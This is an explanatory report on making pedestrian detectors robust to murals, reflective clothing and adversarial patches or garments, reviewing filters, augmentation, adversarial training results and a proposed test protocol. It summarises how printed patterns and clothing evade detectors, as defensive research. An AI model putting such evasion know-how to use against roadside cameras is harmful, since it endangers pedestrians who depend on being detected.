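Zhang and colleagues argue that false alarms on T-shirt patterns are not a major concern, because a detector doesn't need the print to recognise the person. Their results support this, since the filter did not lower AP on ordinary photographs. But such photographs mostly show plain clothes and ground, so a loss on the few with busy patterns might not show in the average.

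Blurring a mural could help or hinder detection. The software might blur the pedestrian's legs along with the paint around them. But it might also turn a busy mural into patches of soft colour, and since plain coloured crosswalks caused no misses at Clemson, a detector might work better with a blurred mural than with a sharp one. The effect of filtering reflective strips lit by headlamps is also uncertain. The strips are small, bright and sharp-edged, and a filter that darkens them could remove either the source of the confusion or the only visible part of the person.

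If the operator sets the filter to raise an alarm whenever it finds a suspicious region, a camera above a painted crosswalk would raise one in every frame. The version of Jedi in *SpaNN* avoids most of these alarms by reporting an attack only if removing the region changes the predictions. Running each filter on the nine murals from Clemson, with the plain crossing as the control, would show how much of the pedestrians it erases and whether it recovers any of the three in ten pedestrians that the worst murals hid.

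## Can detectors be trained to withstand unusual scenes and deliberate patterns?

Training can help with both unusual scenes and deliberate patterns. Some detectors now cope better with weather that was absent from their training images, and others have become much harder to fool with printed patterns. Retraining changes the detector's own weights and, unlike a filter, doesn't slow it down afterwards. But a method that prepares a detector for fog or a mural may do nothing against an attacker, and vice versa.

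### Average cases and worst cases

For unusual but natural scenes, an engineer wants the lowest average loss over all the conditions that the camera will meet:

minimise over θ: E_d[ R_d(θ) ], where R_d(θ) = E[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ] over images from condition d

Here θ is the detector's weights, x an image, f_θ(x) the detector's output and y the true boxes. The loss ℓ grows with the detector's errors. A condition d might be fog, or a street with a mural. *Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception* (2026) uses this objective for detectors that combine cameras with radar. It points out that engineers cannot minimise the loss directly, because they have no images from future conditions. They minimise it on the conditions they have and hope the result carries over to new ones.

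Against an attacker, the engineer wants the lowest loss under the most harmful change:

minimise over θ: E_x[ max_δ ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The change to the image is δ, and the maximum runs over every change that the engineer has decided to allow for.

Suppose a city has 100 equally common road surfaces. Detector A finds 90% of pedestrians on each of them. Detector B finds 99% on 99 surfaces and nobody on the last one. B is better on average because it finds 98% of pedestrians overall. But an attacker who can choose the surface will choose the last one, where B finds nobody and A still finds 90%.

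A detector that does well in the worst case may not do well on average. If the engineer allows only for patches on people's chests, the worst case does not include fog or murals. The detector may also lose accuracy on ordinary scenes as it improves on the worst ones.

### Training for unusual scenes

The simplest remedy is to collect more varied images. Ma and colleagues trained their crosswalk detector on 360 frames from one junction. Footage from a hundred junctions would add much more than thousands of extra frames from the same camera, which would show the same road. When training across datasets, engineers combine published collections of street scenes from several countries and keep one aside as a test. The YOLOv7 model that lost 56 points when it moved from German to American streets had trained on a single collection.

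Image augmentation creates variations of existing images. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) separates changes in appearance, such as random colours, blur and rotation, from changes in content. Content changes include blanking out a rectangle, blending two images and pasting objects from one scene into another. Pasting lets engineers show rare objects more often than they occur in the original images.

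Pasting people onto varied backgrounds is the most relevant technique for painted crosswalks. If the same pedestrian appears on grey asphalt, grass and a painted bird, the ground no longer helps to predict where people are. Training stops strengthening the weights that respond to grey asphalt, because they no longer reduce the loss. The drawback is that real surroundings contain useful information. The detector that Saha and colleagues rebuilt to ignore most of its surroundings was 17 points worse on normal images.

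Pasting people into training images can also teach the detector to find cut-out outlines instead of people, if every such outline contains a person. Engineers can prevent this by cutting out and pasting other things in the same way, including pieces of empty road.

Synthetic images can further widen the range of training examples. The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) cites an experiment in which a large set of simulated pictures of military vehicles improved a detector that had only a few real ones. *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method for placing 3D models of pedestrians in real street photographs, with correct perspective and matching light. The method keeps the real street because detectors trained only on synthetic images do much worse on real ones.

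More synthetic examples do not always help. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2025), researchers used an image generator to produce more pictures of people with rare attributes for training systems that describe people a detector has already found. Recognition of most attributes improved as the number of generated pictures grew, but recognition of short skirts did not.

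### Results in unseen weather

Much of the recent evidence comes from a benchmark with five kinds of weather and light. According to *Single-Domain Generalized Object Detection by Balancing Domain Diversity and Invariance* (2025), the detector trains on 19,395 images from clear days and is tested on clear nights, fog, rain at dusk and rain at night. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) gives separate results for people. Its detectors take their features from the image generator Stable Diffusion.

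| Method | AP for people, fog | AP for people, clear night |
|---|---|---|
| IterNorm (2019) | 26.0% | 26.6% |
| IBN-Net (2018) | 26.2% | 29.2% |
| SW (2019) | 30.7% | 31.5% |
| Generalized Diffusion Detector, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 48.3% | 54.5% |
| Generalized Diffusion Detector, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51.5% | 55.4% |

The gain over the best older method is about 18 to 24 points, but the older methods are easy to beat. A 2024 method, for which the paper gives only the mean over all seven classes, reached 38.3% in fog and 38.0% at night. The new detectors beat it by 5 to 6 points in fog and 8 to 9 at night.

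Fog and darkness were also "unseen" only in the detector's own training images, which showed only clear days. Stable Diffusion had trained on an enormous number of pictures from the web, which must have included both. The result is still useful to an engineer, who can start from such a model too, but it is weaker evidence that a detector can cope with something entirely new. Some of the 3,775 foggy images also come from Cityscapes, a collection recorded in fair weather, so somebody presumably added the fog digitally.

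*CD-FKD* (2026) uses the same conditions but a different technique, distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the features that another computes. It reports better results than earlier methods both in the unseen conditions and on clear days, so training for variety need not reduce accuracy on ordinary scenes. However, *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection across different conditions, finds that researchers have paid much less attention to training for unknown conditions than to adapting a detector to a known one. Most methods for unknown conditions rely on augmentation, little of it designed for detectors, and there are few benchmarks.

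None of these experiments trained detectors on painted crosswalks or reflective clothing. The gap would be easy to fill for murals, because the method Ma and colleagues used to place artworks under real pedestrians could produce training images as well as test images.

Reflective clothing is harder to train for, because making an image randomly brighter or darker does not imitate a strip that shines in the headlamps while the rest of the body stays dark. Developers would need night footage of people in such clothing, or a renderer that models how the material reflects light. The Subaru and the Toyota braked for nearly every outfit, so a car can cope with reflective clothing, but the track tests don't show whether training or equipment made the difference.

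### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training approximates the worst-case objective by alternating between an attack and a repair. Each round has two steps:

1. With the weights fixed, a search changes the training image so as to raise the detector's loss. This is the calculation that attackers use to design a pattern.
2. With the changed image fixed, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss, using the same true boxes as before.

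Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.9, and the loss is −ln(score), or 0.11. The search finds a pattern that cuts the score to 0.2, which raises the loss to 1.61. The update then adjusts the weights until the score with that pattern is 0.6. A new search may find another pattern that lowers the score to 0.3, so the two steps have to be repeated many thousands of times.

The changes that the search may make determine what the detector learns to resist. Researchers have mostly allowed faint changes to every pixel, typically no more than 4 of the 255 steps between black and white. People can't see such changes, and nobody can make them in the street, because they require access to the image inside the camera. A patch alters fewer pixels but does so strongly, and a garment strongly alters almost every pixel that shows the person.

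Training a detector to withstand one kind of unusual scene or deliberate pattern does not guarantee that it will withstand others. Zhang and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN detector trained on images with faint changes. Under an attack using such changes, its average precision (AP) was 93.31%, compared with 12.25% for an ordinary detector. But the training gave practically no benefit against the printed T-shirt pattern.

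### PBCAT: patches and faint changes together

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained detectors on patches and faint changes to the image at the same time. They wanted the detectors to resist printed patterns of any kind, including whole garments, without training on garments.

During training, each object in an image has a 50% chance of receiving a patch. The patch goes to a random position near the middle of the object's box. If it were always in the same place, the detector could use it to work out where the box should be. The program divides the patch into 64 small squares, computes how strongly each one affects the loss, and keeps the 32 that affect it most. On a pedestrian whose box measures 40 by 100 pixels, these squares cover about 12% of the box. The program then adds faint changes to the whole image.

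Searching for the best patch on every object would normally take too long. *IPG* (2025) calls it impractical to make a new patch at every step of a detector's training, because there are so many possible positions. Li and colleagues calculate that one earlier method, designed for classifiers, would need n × (t + k) passes through the network for each update, with n objects, t steps to choose a position and k steps to improve the pattern. With ten people, five position steps and ten pattern steps, that is 150 passes. PBCAT needs one, because it uses the same calculation to update both the weights and the pattern. This shortcut makes each search much less thorough, but the tests afterwards used full attacks.

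Li and colleagues designed those attacks against each trained detector, with full access to its weights. The table gives AP for people under the 2019 board pattern, the 2022 tiled fabric and the 2023 camouflage suit, all in digital tests.

| Detector | Training | Board | Tiled fabric | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | Faint changes | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
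| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FCOS | Faint changes | 29.9% | 30.1% | 17.7% |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| DN-DETR | Faint changes | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

PBCAT was the best method on every measure for every detector. Its gains are uneven, though large against clothing. Training FCOS on faint changes left it much more vulnerable to the board than ordinary training did. Li and colleagues stress that PBCAT beats the version trained on faint changes by 28.1 points, but it beats the ordinarily trained version by only 4.1.

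Attacks were much less effective when the attacker had no access to the detector. Two other methods designed patterns on an ordinary Faster R-CNN, and the PBCAT-trained version had an AP of 90.9% against one method's patterns and 86.3% against the other's.

### Which part of the training helps?

Li and colleagues also trained versions of Faster R-CNN with parts of the method missing.

| Added to the training images | Board | Tiled fabric | Camouflage |
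|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Faint changes only | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Square patch and faint changes | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Random half of the small squares, and faint changes | 59.0% | 14.2% | 47.0% |
| Most harmful half, and faint changes (PBCAT) | 77.6% | 63.3% | 56.4% |

(The paper gives PBCAT's result against the fabric as 63.3% here and 60.2% in its main comparison, without explaining the difference.)

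Training on square patches alone did not help, even against the square board. The detector had apparently learned to resist only the kind of patch produced in its own training. Adding a square patch to the faint changes helped against the board but made the detector worse against both kinds of clothing. Choosing the most harmful squares was the only method that improved all three results.

It is not clear why the share of squares kept matters so much. Against the fabric, keeping the chosen 50% gave 60.2%, while keeping 30% gave 43.7% and keeping 70% gave 19.0%. A method this sensitive to one setting may need retuning for every detector. The researchers also seem to have picked the settings using the same attacks they report results on, which would somewhat inflate the final figures.

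Training with larger patches made the detector less robust, though one might expect it to help against whole garments. Doubling the patch's width and height lowered AP from 50.8% to 24.6% against the fabric, and from 78.3% to 63.4% against the board. Li and colleagues guess that a large patch hides so much of the person that the detector has little left to learn from. They did not try training on figures in rendered clothing, which would leave the head, hands and outline visible.

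### Work since PBCAT

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues combined a spectral filter with adversarial training. The combination does better than PBCAT against the board and the fabric, but slightly worse against the camouflage. The ordinary detectors in the two papers score within half a point of each other, so the figures are roughly comparable. The papers share four authors, yet the later one does not include PBCAT. An obvious next experiment would be to put the filter in front of a PBCAT-trained detector.

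In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when attacker and defender keep responding to each other. They designed patches against a YOLOv10 detector, retrained the detector on images containing those patches, then designed new patches against the retrained version. They repeated this for several rounds.

When each round of retraining used only the newest patches, the detector partly lost its resistance to the previous ones. Keeping all the old patches in the training set prevented this. But new patches still worked in every version of the experiment, and retraining restored only part of the lost accuracy. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough.

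The control, a grey rectangle the same size as the patch, lowered AP from 0.59 to 0.52 on a strict measure that averages over several IoU levels. In the simplest version, with one new patch per round, the designed patches lowered AP by a further 0.10 on average and 0.16 at most. Covering part of the person therefore explains a good share of the total loss.

Bayer and colleagues also tried the patches on 21 other YOLO models that had received no adversarial training. When the retraining had kept all the old patches, patches from later rounds tended to work better against these models, though the trend was uneven. Hardening one operator's detector could therefore lead attackers to patterns that work better against other operators' detectors. The experiments were all digital. The patches used in training were also larger than those in the tests, which may have made the retraining look less effective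 than it could be.

The two methods may have produced different results because Bayer and colleagues retrained on a few finished patches, while PBCAT changes its patch at every step. *IPG* warns that a detector may resist only the patches used in its training, and training on a few fixed patches makes that more likely. The comparison is loose because the detectors and measures also differ.

### What the training costs

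Training detectors to withstand these conditions only slightly reduces their accuracy on ordinary photographs. PBCAT lowered Faster R-CNN's AP from 96.2% to 95.4%, and the retrained YOLOv10 models lost at most 0.01. The photographs in the PBCAT test mostly show upright people at fairly close range, so the results might not reveal a loss on distant pedestrians. There is reason to expect one, because in the tests with adversarial clothing, an adversarially trained detector did worse as the wearer moved away.

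Another PBCAT result suggests that resistance is limited in crowded everyday scenes. On COCO photographs, an attack placed a small patch tailored to each object over 1% to 5% of its box. This reduced AP for people to 34.5% with the PBCAT detector and 17.5% with the ordinary one. The attack is stronger than a real one because nobody could print a separate patch for every photograph in advance, but its patches were also much smaller than a shirt.

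PBCAT takes moderately more computing time than training on faint changes. With eight graphics cards, it took 44 hours instead of 34 to train Faster R-CNN, and 48 instead of 32 to train DN-DETR. Li and colleagues call the increase slight, though it is 50% for DN-DETR.

A bigger obstacle for many cameras is that the method has to start from a network that has already had adversarial training. Such networks exist for common designs like ResNet-50 but not for the custom networks inside YOLO models, so Li and colleagues left YOLO out. Zhang and colleagues trained a YOLOv8 detector on faintly altered images, but its original feature network lost too much accuracy. They replaced that network with ResNet-50, and the detector still did poorly on ordinary photographs.

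The main weakness is still attacks of a kind the detector was not trained on. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* reports that its clothes, which target ordinary and thermal cameras together, succeeded at least 70% of the time against eight defences, including a traditional form of adversarial training. In rendered images, a detector trained on faint changes had an AP of 11.08% against the unrestricted clothing pattern that defeated nine defences in 2025, and 5.97% against a similar pattern designed against that detector alone. Li and colleagues did not test PBCAT against either pattern. Their only evidence from real garments is four videos filmed by other researchers, in which the PBCAT detector found the wearer in most frames, though they give no count. The clothes were older than PBCAT, so nobody had designed them to beat it.

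Adversarial training may also help detectors find people in harmless but unusual clothes. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* included a control test on computer-rendered people wearing a random texture. Training on faint adversarial changes raised AP on this test from 88.52% to 93.72% for Faster R-CNN and from 63.67% to 91.56% for FCOS. If this held for real clothes and murals, the same training would help with both unusual scenes and deliberate patterns. But the people in the test were rendered, and the retrained detectors also had different starting networks and training schedules from the ordinary ones, which might explain the gain.

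### A proposed test for a roadside camera

The following proposed test is designed to address the flaws of the published experiments. It would compare three versions of one camera's detector: the original, one trained on varied backgrounds, and one with adversarial training.

The evaluators divide the footage by walk and by day, so that no walk or day appears in both the training and the test images. They also need many walks. If a detector finds the person in all of 300 independent walks, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of walkers. With only 30 such walks, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. The Clemson frames covered only a few dozen walks.

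A detector trained on images that include painted birds may do well on painted bees only because it has learned to ignore painted animals. To test it on unfamiliar artwork, the evaluators would train it on three of the four types of artwork from Clemson, test it on the fourth, and repeat until each type has been held out.

In digital tests, the evaluators cut out the pedestrians and paste them back onto the plain crossing, as a control, and onto each mural. They attribute any drop in detection between the original frames and the control to the editing, and only the further drop on a mural to the artwork.

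The operator decides how many false alarms an hour are acceptable, and the evaluators choose a detection threshold that meets this limit on ordinary footage. They then use the same threshold for every surface, outfit and attack. The results should include recall, false alarms and the longest run of missed frames in each walk.

The evaluators should test images at the camera's own resolution and report results by distance. Zhang and colleagues shrank every picture to 416 by 416 pixels, which would reduce a pedestrian 100 pixels tall in a frame 1,920 pixels wide to about 22 pixels. Defences that look for patches also have trouble with small figures. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* reports that on high-resolution road images PAD, one such defence, often missed the patch and sometimes mistook a building behind the pedestrian for one.

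In physical trials, the evaluators film the same crossing before and after painting, by day, at night and on wet ground. The walkers should differ in age, height and build, and include wheelchair users and people in reflective workwear. If painting the road is too expensive, printed mats could replace the mural, though they would reflect light differently from paint.

A separate team of evaluators receives the finished detector with all its defences and tries to beat it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that attacks tailored to a particular defence got past many existing ones, including Segment and Complete, while PAD held up well. A defence can look strong because its design makes gradients hard to compute, so the team should also use searches that need only the detector's scores. Bayer and colleagues needed about three and a half hours per patch on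 one graphics card, so thirty attempts would take less than five days. The team would then print the most successful patterns and film them alongside ordinary clothes and a random pattern. It should keep at least one kind of attack secret from the developers until the end.

Evaluations should separately report average recall on the unfamiliar artworks, recall on the worst of them, and recall under the most successful attack. A city choosing a mural needs the first two figures, and an operator who expects people to try to evade the camera needs the third.
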